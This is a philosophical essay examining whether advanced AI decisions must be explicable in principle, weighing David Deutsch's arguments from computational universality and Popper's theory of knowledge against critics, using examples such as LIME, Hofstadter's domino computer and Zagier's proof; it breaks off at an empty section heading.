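# Whether the decisions of advanced AI agents must be explicable in principle

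## What it means for a decision to be explicable in principle

Some philosophers and scientists, most notably the physicist David Deutsch, hold that any decision an intelligent agent makes has an explanation that people could understand with enough effort. Others hold that a sufficiently advanced AI would make some decisions that people could never understand. The two sides often mean different things by "explain" and "understand".

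Suppose a bank's program declines a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank could print out every arithmetic operation the program performed on the file. It could tell the applicant that the program weighs debt against income and would have approved the loan with half the debt. Or it could argue that the refusal was right because people in that position usually fail to repay. An applicant who wanted one of these answers would not be satisfied with another.

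The printout is a trace, the complete step-by-step record of the computation that produced the decision. The remark about debt is an explanation, an account of why the program made this decision rather than another and what it would have decided in other cases. The bank's defence of the refusal is a justification, a set of reasons for thinking the decision was good, which may have played no part in producing it. Understanding, which the applicant may still lack, means grasping the explanation well enough to use it, for example to predict what the program would do with a friend's application or to notice that the bank entered a debt twice.

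An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it fits the outcome but misdescribes the process. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of LIME, a popular tool for explaining opaque programs after the fact. When a program refuses a loan to an applicant named Steve, LIME builds a simple linear model that would also have refused him. It then takes its explanation from that model, for example that Steve would have got the loan if his income were higher. Another applicant, Stacey, gets a different linear model, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. Neither model is guaranteed to reflect how the bank's program reached its decisions.

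Babic and colleagues would rather have justifications than explanations. They draw a comparison with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion rather than what actually led the judge to the decision, and they conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. They also imagine a perfectly transparent rule for allocating donor organs that gives patients a lower score for driving a red sports car. That rule's decisions would be indefensible even though anyone could explain them. Whether a decision has a good justification is therefore no evidence of whether it has an explanation people could follow.

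Many companies and public bodies, including Microsoft and Google, have endorsed an ethical principle of explicability, under which AI decisions ought to come with explanations. Robbins (2019) objects in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that this duty attaches to particular decisions, such as refusing a loan, and not to the kind of machine that makes them. "Must be explicable" can also mean that someone would be able to explain any possible decision, whether or not anyone is owed an explanation. That is the sense discussed here.

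### The domino that stays standing

A description can be true, exact and well supported without explaining anything. Most theories of explanation allow for this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, which gives the example of a bird guidebook. An entry can describe a species accurately without explaining why it develops or behaves as it does.

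The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a purer case in his book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), a computer made of dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) describe how it works in *Beyond World Models*. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so the same stretch of dominoes can carry one signal after another. Stretches fork, join and run in loops, and with the right layout and timing they carry out a program that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. The falling pattern sets off loops that try possible divisors, such as 2, 3 and 5. A signal then runs down a "divisor stretch" if one of them divides 641, or down a "prime stretch" if none does.

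When the domino network is run on 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. We could explain why one of them is still standing by saying that none of its neighbours fell, that none of their neighbours fell either, and so on back through the network. The full explanation would list every collision in the run and note that this domino was not in any of them. A much shorter explanation is that 641 is prime.

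Deutsch reviewed the book that year in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, and considered the short answer more fundamental. He wrote that it was "arbitrary and fallacious" to rank explanations in terms of microscopic physics above those in terms of larger patterns or abstractions.

The short answer, that 641 is prime, also lets us predict what happens with other numbers. The domino falls for 642, which is even, and stands for 643, which is prime. Anyone who knows that the machine tests for primes can work this out without running it, even if the machine has a different layout or is made of transistors. The list of collisions covers only a single run. Deutsch also wants a good explanation to be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for what it explains. If we replace "prime" with "odd", the explanation still fits 641 but fails for 639,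 which is odd and divisible by 3. The list of collisions could include any number of detours and extra loops and still end with the domino standing.

Someone could add "641 is prime" to the trace, but they would first have to see that primality mattered. Gupta and Pruthi consider a similar proposal and answer that the understanding then comes from whoever adds the entry.

Hofstadter backed away from his own argument when he came to minds. He reasoned that physical laws already determine what matter does, so a mind cannot push any of it around. Deutsch replied that physical laws don't push anything either, because they are predictions and explanations, and not the only ones available.

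Deutsch seems right about this domino, but the example favours his view. The short explanation relies on the machine working as intended. If a domino jammed and the divisor stretch fell for 641, number theory would not help, and someone would have to trace the collisions to find the fault. More importantly, a designer built this machine to test for primes, so the short explanation existed before the first domino fell. Nobody designs the way a neural network solves a problem. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs are right, so the network is grown rather than built, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The domino example doesn't show whether anything like "because 641 is prime" explains a grown system's decisions.

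### The full text and its readers

In *Probability, explanation, and information*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1981) called a complete explanation the "ideal explanatory text". For an event with causes, this text would cover every node and link in the causal network leading up to it, describe the mechanisms, derive the relevant laws from deeper theory, and do all this at every level of analysis. A trace supplies one layer of this text, and the full text would have to include both answers about the domino.

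Wesley Salmon, who discusses Railton's idea at length in his history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, expected such texts to be "brutally large and complicated". Nobody writes them, and Railton did not think anyone should try. In his view, the aim of science is to be able, in principle, to produce any part of the text that someone might ask for, and an everyday explanation succeeds if it conveys correct information about some part. The questioner's interests and background determine which part is worth bringing out, but not what the text contains. Salmon gives the example of an astrological account of John F. Kennedy's assassination. The positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth appear nowhere in the ideal text, so they do not explain the assassination, however interested the audience is in astrology.

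Railton also held that people do not completely understand an event if its ideal text contains nodes or links they could not fill in even in principle. The dispute about AI can then be stated fairly precisely as whether the ideal text of some machine's decision could contain such a node or link.

Many AI systems draw random numbers as they work, and Railton's treatment of radioactive decay suggests that a decision that depends on such a draw can still be explained. A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts about 6.5 billion years on average, so it is very unlikely to decay in any given minute. On Railton's account, a full explanation of its decay describes how a particle can escape from the nucleus, how likely it is to do so, and the fact that it did. There is no further cause to find. A random draw inside a program leaves even less unexplained, since the program usually computes its "random" numbers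 from a starting value that the operator can store.

A person can have the text and still not understand it. Gupta and Pruthi point out that a correct run of a program amounts to a proof that its input yields its output, and mathematicians have long known that a person can check a proof without understanding it. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps come in this order rather than another, as well as whether each step is valid.

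Gupta and Pruthi's best example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, from 1990, that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. Zagier takes all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y, z for which x² + 4yz equals the prime p. A strange-looking rule sorts these triples into pairs and leaves exactly one over, so their number is odd. A second rule pairs them by swapping y and z. Since the number of triples is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and in that triple y equals z. So p is the sum of two squares, x² + (2y)². Each step is easy to verify, but many mathematicians who have verified them all still struggle to see where the first rule came from. To test for this missing understanding, Gupta and Pruthi borrow from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad and ask whether the reader can pick out the key step, say why it was a natural one to try, and outline the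 strategy. Someone who had checked every line of an AI's trace could fail all of these tests.

Deutsch applies a stricter test in his review of Hofstadter, where he judges claims to understand consciousness largely by whether one could use that understanding to write an artificially intelligent program. People have since built capable neural networks that they do not understand, so building a capable program does not prove that one understands it.

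### Four claims

The thesis that AI decisions must be explicable is really four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before it:

1. Every decision has a complete causal record.
2. Every decision has an explanation more general than that record.
3. People with tools or enhancements could understand that explanation.
4. An unmodified person could understand it within a lifetime.

If a chess program gives up its queen, claim 1 requires only a log of the positions it examined and the scores it gave them. Claim 2 requires an idea that carries over to other games, such as "the sacrifice drags the king into the open". Claim 2 would fail if the move worked only because each of ten million continuations happened to turn out well for a different reason. Claim 3 allows a team of grandmasters, with computers or improved brains, as much time as they need to understand the idea. Claim 4 requires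 that one player could understand it within a single career.

For a digital system, claim 1 is close to trivial. An operator who stores the program, the inputs and the random numbers can run the decision again and log each step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher studying a neural network to a physicist who can see and move every atom, because the researcher can read all the weights, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation. Yet the network remains poorly understood. The exceptions to claim 1 are mostly practical. A company may keep no logs, or chips working in parallel may add numbers in a varying order and round them differently. So the argument that a machine's decisions must be explicable because they are "only computation" establishes only claim 1, which hardly anyone denies, and leaves the other three claims in dispute.

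Claim 2 depends on there being a pattern to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, people understand data when they have found regularities that let them restate it more briefly and predict what comes next, and data with no regularities is incomprehensible. But brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand.

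Claims 3 and 4 depend heavily on their qualifiers. "In principle" sets aside limits of money, patience and current technique, but keeps those of logic and physics. It is less clear which other limits to set aside. Philosophers of science have had a similar disagreement about observation. Bas van Fraassen counted the moons of Jupiter as observable, although people on Earth need a telescope, because a traveller could go and see them with the naked eye. He counted things visible only under a microscope as unobservable, because no journey would bring them into view. Salmon disagreed, holding that a microscope gives real, if indirect, observation. A person who grasps an AI's decision only with another program's help is like someone using a microscope. Claim 3 counts this as understanding, provided the person eventually grasps the explanation rather than just taking the program's word for it. Claim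 4 does not rely on brain implants or a longer life.

Without a limit on "given enough effort", no failure could count against the claim, because if ten years of study were not enough, eleven might be. Claim 4 sets the limit at a lifetime so that the claim could turn out false.

It also matters who must be able to explain the decision. Railton relied on the division of labour among scientists, arguing that for any part of the ideal text, some group could learn to fill it in. But a thousand specialists might together cover every part of a decision that none of them grasps as a whole, and it is hard to say whether they would understand the decision or only have a well-organised record of it.

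Deutsch and other followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, defend the ambitious end of the list. They appeal to computational universality, the ability of one machine to carry out any computation that any other can, given the right program and enough time and memory. They also argue that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood at all. Several thinkers oppose them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths lie as far beyond human brains as quantum theory lies beyond a monkey's. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot, by its nature, form the concepts that some truth requires. The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris has pressed Deutsch on whether a far more capable mind might think in ways people could not follow, and the computer scientist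 Roman Yampolskiy offers impossibility results. Hofstadter came close to the opponents' view, at least about the self, when he wrote that human nature prevents people from understanding their own nature. Deutsch replied that this claim holds only inside Hofstadter's own philosophical framework, and that there was a truth to discover outside it.

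## The argument from computational universality

Deutsch's most direct argument that no AI could have thoughts that people could not understand starts from computational universality. He thinks brains, like ordinary computers, are universal machines, so a superior mind could only be faster than ours or have more memory. The idea of a universal machine goes back to 1936, when the English mathematician Alan Turing asked what a person could calculate by rote.

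### Turing's machine

In logic, an effective method is a procedure that someone can follow by rote, such as long division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and it must produce the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person must be able to carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it must require "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity", which rules out thinking up a new theorem.

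Turing reduced calculation by a human clerk to a few essentials. The clerk can distinguish a limited number of symbols, take in a limited part of the page at a glance, and be in a limited number of relevant states of mind. Anything more elaborate breaks down into small steps. A Turing machine has the same essentials: a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the scanner writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

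Three states are enough for addition. Suppose the tape holds three strokes, a blank square and two more strokes, and the scanner starts at the left. In state 1 it moves right until it reaches the blank, writes a stroke there and goes into state 2. In state 2 it moves right until it reaches the next blank, steps back one square and goes into state 3. In state 3 it erases the stroke beneath it and stops, leaving five strokes. The rules don't refer to numbers, and a clerk could follow them without knowing that they perform addition.

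A Turing machine can do only what its table of rules specifies. But the table is a finite list of symbols, so someone could write it on the tape of a second machine. Turing designed a machine that reads any such table and does what the machine it describes would do. This is the universal machine, and we now call the table on its tape a program. Almost every modern computer works the same way.

The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same limits by another route in the same year. Their joint claim, the Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Several definitions of "effective" that looked nothing like Turing's turned out to cover exactly the same calculations, which is good evidence for the thesis. Some logicians think they can prove it, but Turing thought nobody could. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), he was uncomfortable that the arguments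 for it all came down to "appeals to intuition".

### From clerks to physics

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what people can do by rote. It does not imply that a universal machine can imitate everything in nature, including brains, although writers on the mind have often assumed that it does. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) makes that larger claim separately. Where Turing referred to functions that people would "naturally" regard as computable, it refers to functions that some real physical system could compute.

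Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A perfect simulation is a program that gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs or, if the system is random, the same probability of each output. A computer works by finite means if each step takes at least a fixed amount of time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write out in full. In *Interesting problems*, Nielsen calls this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

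Turing's machine cannot perfectly simulate every finite system in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a system therefore has more possible states than there are finite inputs to put on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It computes no functions from whole numbers to whole numbers that Turing's machine could not, though it can do some tasks faster.

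Deutsch regards the principle, like the conservation of energy, as a claim about the world that a successful physical theory could contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the truth of a closely related thesis an open question. It cites a 1981 result by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start in a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine could calculate. Nobody knows whether such starting states can occur in nature.

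Much of this uncertainty doesn't affect today's AI, which runs on digital computers. Any program for a digital computer is a list of instructions that a person could follow by rote. So people could in principle carry out whatever an AI carries out, even if nature contains processes that no computer can simulate. Deutsch's principle becomes important only when he discusses improving brains.

### The argument step by step

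Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked Deutsch why people should expect to follow a superintelligent alien any better than a chicken follows quantum computing. Deutsch later gave much the same answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. Put together, the two answers make this argument:

1. Explanations are a kind of knowledge, and knowledge is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one way, by computation.
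3. Brains and computers are both universal, so they have the same repertoire of computations.
4. Their hardware can therefore limit them only in speed and memory.
5. People can extend both, using paper, computers and eventually implants.
6. So no explanation is closed to people for reasons of hardware.

On the second step, Deutsch told Harris that physical objects can compute only in "the Turing mode". On the fourth, he told Patel that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". He added that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He told Harris in conclusion that there is "no fundamental reason within the explanation why we can't understand it".

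He also addressed the suspicion that some kinds of thought need a special organ. Suppose that love, or mathematical insight, depends on a particular part of the brain, and that someone is born without it. That part works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a surgeon could in principle implant an artificial device that computes the right signals and does the same job. This answer assumes that a computer can simulate brain tissue, which follows from Deutsch's principle but not from Turing's thesis.

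### Running a program and understanding it

A clerk can add strokes without knowing that he is adding, which is a problem for this argument. In 1945 Turing described the problems his planned electronic computer would handle as ones that could be "solved by human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". In 1948 he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is "in effect a universal machine". People are universal in Turing's sense because they can follow any rules, and they can do so without knowing what the rules are for.

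The philosopher John Searle based a thought experiment on the same point. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes those back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know a word of Chinese.

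The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded that computers manipulate symbols without grasping their meaning. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. One common answer, the systems reply, grants that the man does not understand Chinese but holds that the whole room, including the rulebook, does. Even if that is right, someone who worked through an AI's program by hand would be in the man's position, carrying out the steps without understanding what they meant.

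Working through a large language model's computation by hand would also take far longer than a lifetime. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a model with a trillion parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about 2 × 10¹² operations. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would need about 63,000 years. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the time in proportion.

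If all eight billion people alive could share the work perfectly, producing one token would take them about four minutes, and a thousand-token answer would take about three days. Together they would have carried out every step of the AI's decision, but they still might not be able to explain why the AI made it.

Calculation and understanding can come apart in the other direction too. The Ackermann function, a standard example in the theory of computation, takes two whole numbers and follows three rules:

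- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), when m is at least 1
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), when both are at least 1

When m is 1, the function adds 2 to n. When m is 2, it doubles n and adds 3. When m is 3, it grows like the powers of two, and when m is 4, like towers of powers, so that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Someone with unlimited paper and time could calculate A(5, 5) from the rules and learn almost nothing from the digits. But a person could understand why the numbers grow so fast without that calculation, by noticing in an afternoon that each value of m repeats the operation of the previous value.

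The second person's success is encouraging for Deutsch because it shows that an explanation can be far shorter than the calculation it explains. But this function comes from three short rules that somebody wrote deliberately. Claim 2, that every decision has an explanation more general than its trace, depends on whether a trained network's decisions have anything comparable to those rules behind them.

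### Understanding as a program

Deutsch could accept all of this, because his argument doesn't require anyone to run the AI's program. He thinks understanding is a computation. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that a perfect simulation of a mind might have "no one home". Deutsch pointed to his head and replied that "there ain't nothing here but computation". In his view, anyone who thinks subjective experience needs something beyond the computation is a dualist, someone who believes in a mind over and above the physical brain.

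If he is right, then for anything a being understands, there is a program that amounts to understanding it. A brain with enough memory could run that program as part of its own thinking, which is different from consulting a rulebook. Searle would disagree, but people who accept the systems reply have little reason to.

This version of the argument is much better, but it covers only what some being could understand in the first place. A chess program can find a winning move without understanding why it wins, just as the three-state machine adds without understanding addition. If a decision had no explanation beyond its trace, no program would amount to understanding it, and extra hardware would not help. So the argument from universality assumes claim 2. It supports the conditional claim that if an AI or an alien can understand something, then people with enough hardware could run a program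 that understands it too.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A critic could answer that the understanding then belongs to Einstein and the pencil together, as it belongs to the room and not the man. A person with a computer might likewise be cleverer than the person alone and still not know what the pair had worked out. But unlike the man in the room, Einstein used the pencil for steps he could not hold in his head and got a result short enough to hold there and reason with further. A tool helps someone understand when it turns a long calculation into something they can think with, which takes more than finishing the calculation.

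### Memory that never runs out

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, which no real machine has. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many configurations, so there are calculations it can never complete. Deutsch often writes of a "jump to universality", in which a small change to a system that can do a few things suddenly lets it do everything that systems of its kind can do. Some critics reply that there is no such jump, because a finite system cannot become infinite.

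Deutsch's side replies that the memory need only be extendable. His 1985 model has an infinite memory "of which only a finite portion is ever used". Any calculation that ends uses a finite length of tape, and whoever is running it can add more if it runs low. Deutsch told Walker that the computer he was speaking through was "a very good approximation" to a universal machine, because the conversation was not running into its limits.

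The jump to universality is then a matter of design. A simple pocket calculator with a thousand times the memory would still do only arithmetic, but a machine that reads its program from memory can run more programs as its memory grows. Deutsch made the same distinction when Patel asked whether a computer could simulate the whole universe. He said it could not, partly because it would have to simulate itself, but that it would lack time and memory, not computational capacity. He thinks people understand universality only once they separate capacity from time and memory.

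That is a fair defence of the concept, but I would hesitate to extend it to brains without argument.

A Turing machine reads one square at a time, so added tape works as well as the original. But a person may need to hold several ideas in mind at once to understand something. If an explanation had ten thousand parts that made sense only in combination, a library could store them all, but a reader could still take in only a few at a time. Mathematicians get around this by treating a long proof as a single result and building on it, which works as long as the parts can be grouped.

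Deutsch talks mostly about total storage. He suggested to Harris that an alien's idea might take up a terabyte when a brain holds 100 gigabytes, "or whatever the capacity of our brain is". A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. On his rough figure nobody could memorise the model, but nobody would need to if the explanation of its decision were much shorter than the model.

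### Better brains

When an explanation is too big for a person, Deutsch proposes increasing the person's memory and speed. He told Harris that people have been doing this for thousands of years, through language, writing and now computers, and that implants would carry it further. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. Deutsch's argument requires only that the laws of physics allow it, and his 1985 principle supports that claim. If a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, it can simulate a brain, and engineers could then run the simulation faster and give it more memory.

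Writing and implants are less alike than he suggests, though. Reading notes on paper doesn't alter the reader's brain, so anything learned from them has been understood by an unmodified person. An implant that lets someone hold more in mind changes the reader. The long history of writing is therefore good evidence of what tools can do for people as they are, but much weaker evidence about implants.

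*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a short online critique of Deutsch, objects that radically enhancing people would create a different kind of intelligence and would not show that human intelligence was already universal. This objection fails against claim 3, because that claim explicitly allows enhancements, but it succeeds against claim 4, that an unmodified person could understand the explanation within a lifetime.

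Suppose an engineer gets an implant that lets her understand some AI's decision. She still might not be able to explain it to her brother, who has no implant, and she might not have been able to understand it herself before she got it. Explaining it to him might be like explaining to a five-year-old how abstract algebra bears on the design of transistors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols correctly but would have no idea why anyone was doing it. Unlike the child, who will grow up, her brother may never become more able than he is now.

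Harris had summed up Deutsch's view as a claim about "human beings as we currently are", and Deutsch did not correct him. Yet Deutsch's answer relied on enhancement for any idea too large for a present-day brain. That answer supports claim 3 but not claim 4.

### Two meanings of "universal"

Deutsch has not always set time and memory aside. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he wrote that universal computers can be built that do not need impracticably large resources, and said he would use "universality" in that stricter sense from then on. He was thinking of quantum computers. Turing's machine is not universal in this sense, because it would need too much memory and time to imitate a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can do so by multiplying large tables of numbers, but the tables double in size with each two-state part of the quantum computer. For 300 parts, a table would need about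 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Whether a person with a pencil is universal depends on what "impracticably large" means. Computer scientists usually mean that the resources needed for imitation grow out of all proportion as the task gets bigger. Someone imitating an ordinary AI by hand is slower by an enormous factor, but that factor stays about the same however long the program runs, so the person is universal in this sense. In the everyday sense, spending 63,000 years on one word is impracticable, so the person is not universal. If the AI ran on a large quantum computer, the person would not be universal in either sense.

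This is a problem for the argument, because each sense has a drawback. If time and memory don't count, an unaided person is universal, but "universal" then covers tasks that would outlast any civilisation. If resources that are impracticable in the everyday sense are ruled out, only people with machines can keep up with an AI, and the argument doesn't support claim 4. In his conversations with Harris and Patel, Deutsch used the looser sense and relied on enhancement to make up for people's limited time and memory.

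### The missing program

Deutsch told Walker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. With enough extra memory it could run any program that his brain could, yet nobody expects it to understand quantum theory. He explained to Pinker that a universal machine "can be programmed to" perform any computation, but someone still has to create the knowledge in the program. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if surgeons could make the right intricate changes to its neurons. So on his own view, universal hardware cannot explain why people understand things that apes and washing machine chips don't.

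A computer can run a new program as soon as someone loads it, but a person has to learn new ideas starting from the ones they already have, and nobody can wipe a brain and start again. Some critics suspect that inborn structures, such as the grammar Noam Chomsky thinks children have, permanently restrict the ideas a brain can take in. Deutsch told Patel that software can be genetic but "that doesn't mean it's immutable". He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, although nothing about his brain prevents him. The example is convincing because many people speak Mandarin, but an idea that nobody has ever learned would be a harder case.

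Deutsch himself distinguishes computing from explaining. He told Patel that he has a "twofold" reason for thinking AIs will have the same range as people, one part about hardware and the other about software. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says there could conceivably be levels of universality between an AI and a "universal explainer". A defender of Deutsch who writes as alanf on the forum LessWrong points out that he would hardly need such levels if he thought every universal computer could explain things.

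The hardware half of the argument does imply that a person with tools could reproduce any kind of computation an AI performs, so an AI could not be beyond people in that respect. To show that people could also understand the computation, Deutsch needs the further premise that people are universal explainers, which he bases on Popper's account of how knowledge grows.

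## The argument from Popper's theory of knowledge

Deutsch takes his view of how people come to understand things from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to solve the problem of induction. People seem to learn general rules from particular cases, but no number of white swans proves that the next one will be white, and any list of observations fits countless different rules. Popper answered that people guess at theories and then look for mistakes in them, rather than deriving them from observations.

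Around 450 BC, the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras guessed that the stars were distant suns. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) calls this a bold conjecture and notes that Popper left it to psychologists to work out how people think of such things. Where a guess comes from has no bearing on whether it is true. Observations matter later, when people decide which guesses to throw out. Popper called this "the method of trial and the elimination of error", in a passage that Deutsch quotes in an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012).

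Evolution works in much the same way. Mutations produce variants without foresight, and natural selection removes most of the ones that do badly. Popper concluded that genes contain knowledge, for example about how to build an eye, although no animal knows how to build one. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he also wrote that a table of logarithms contains knowledge even if a computer calculated and printed it and nobody has read it.

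Deutsch's version is stricter than most scientists would accept. Deutsch (2015) argues in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* that experiments never support a theory, even when the result matches its prediction. A result that doesn't match creates a problem, but people should drop the theory only when they have a better explanation of the same facts. For example, when physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, nobody came up with a good new law of physics, and the best explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

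### Hard-to-vary explanations

People reject most guesses as bad explanations, without testing them. Deutsch considers an explanation bad if it seems not to account for the facts, if it conflicts with other good explanations, or if someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

His favourite example of an adaptable explanation is the Greek myth of the seasons, in which winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in other gods and other quarrels and still explain why winter comes every year. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The geometry means that when it is summer in Greece it must be winter in Australia, and nobody could change that prediction while keeping the tilt.

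LIME's explanations of loan refusals fail the same test. LIME fits a new model to each applicant, so its account can change with every case, which makes it about as informative as the myth.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a paper about judging explanations of neural networks, offers a formula for the idea. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) measures how accurately E accounts for the data and k(E) measures how complex it is. E is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum, which means that no small edit would raise its score. Adding a special exception might improve the accuracy slightly, but it would also add complexity.

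This formula seems too broad. Training a neural network also means adjusting it until small changes no longer improve the fit, often with a penalty for large weights. A well-trained network could therefore come close to a local maximum, yet hardly anyone would call a list of a billion weights an explanation. Elton's distinction between internal and external variability helps here. Internal variability is how far someone can change a theory's parts without changing its predictions, and external variability is how much they must change it to predict new kinds of data. Networks have a lot of internal variability. If a layer has 1,000 units, an engineer can shuffle them into any order, moving their connections with them, without changing the network's outputs.

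The blogger sweetlyrational, in *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, objects that calling an explanation "hard to vary" may only mean that the person judging it can't think of a variation. Deutsch partly concedes this in his 2015 paper. He treats truth as a fixed property of a theory, but says that how good an explanation is depends on what else people know at the time. A good explanation of an AI's decision could therefore be false, and it might stay in use until somebody thought of a better one.

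### From guessing to explaining

Deutsch holds that every human being is a universal explainer, able to create and understand any explanation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he bases part of his case on how our ancestors learned to make fire. A child watching an elder cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling could not copy such a long routine without guessing what each step was for. Apes can copy behaviour without understanding it, but only if it is fairly simple. So people were explaining things long before science existed, and they used this ability mainly to imitate one another.

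Deutsch then extends the point to machines. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and writes that all thinking entities "must create such knowledge in fundamentally the same way", whether they are biological or artificial. If that is right, a superintelligent machine would have to guess at explanations and criticise them, as people do, and its decisions would rest on the explanations that survived that criticism. One explainer can state an explanation and another can criticise and learn it, so people could learn the machine's explanations too.

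This would fill the gap in the argument from computational universality, in which claim 2 was an unsupported premise. Popper's theory seems to provide a more general explanation than the trace does, at least for thinkers' decisions.

The first half of this reasoning is strong. The problem of induction is a problem of logic, so it applies to a machine as much as to a person. However fast a computer is, its observations will fit more than one theory, and it will need some way of proposing theories and rejecting bad ones.

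But trial and error doesn't have to produce explanations. On Popper's own account, evolution works by trial and error, and it has never produced an explanation. So even if every intelligent machine must learn by conjecture and criticism in the broad sense that includes evolution, its knowledge could be more like a gene than a theory. Deutsch can reply that such a machine wouldn't be thinking, but that follows from how he defines the word. A machine that didn't think in his sense could still make very important decisions.

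### Knowledge that nobody has stated

Deutsch uses the term "inexplicit knowledge" for knowledge that works without anyone having put it into words. He gave Patel the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf has never seen this arrangement of trees, but Deutsch said it can find its way around each one because of a "vast amount of knowledge in the wolf genes". Patel had asked about a cat that jumps onto a door handle to open the door, which looks very much like having a theory and testing it. Deutsch thought the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also produce this behaviour, without creativity.

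People also rely on inexplicit knowledge. Deutsch told Patel that much of a country's constitution is inexplicit, and that parents respond to a huge amount of information about their children without knowing what most of it is. Elton suggests that the brain has two learning systems, one that resembles deep learning and probably handles most of perception and movement, and a more creative one that produces hard-to-vary explanations. If so, even a universal explainer makes many of its decisions without consulting an explanation, as when a driver brakes before noticing why.

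This means an AI can be an explainer without having an explanation behind each decision. For example, it could be a brilliant theorist and still choose its next experiment on a hunch. Popper's lack of interest in where guesses come from makes the problem worse. The AI might be able to explain why it kept an idea after criticising it, but not why the idea occurred to it.

Inexplicit knowledge can still have an explanation that people other than its holders find. For more than three thousand years, cooks in Mexico and Central America have boiled maize with lime or ash. Europeans left out this step when they adopted maize, and many of the poor people who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease that causes skin sores, dementia and often death. In the twentieth century, scientists found that pellagra comes from a lack of the vitamin niacin, and that the alkali in lime or ash makes the niacin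 in maize available to the body. The cooks' practice had a short explanation that also covers what happens when the step is left out, although none of the people who developed the practice could have given that explanation.

That case is encouraging for Deutsch, but it also shows how long an explanation can take and how much harm people can do by dropping a practice whose purpose they don't know. Popper's theory doesn't guarantee that every piece of inexplicit knowledge has such a neat explanation. Natural selection keeps whatever works. If a trait depends on thousands of small genetic effects, each of which helped for its own reason, it may have no short explanation. The same could be true of the weights in a network. So for inexplicit decisions, researchers have to check claim 2 case by case.

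### Patel's objection from literacy

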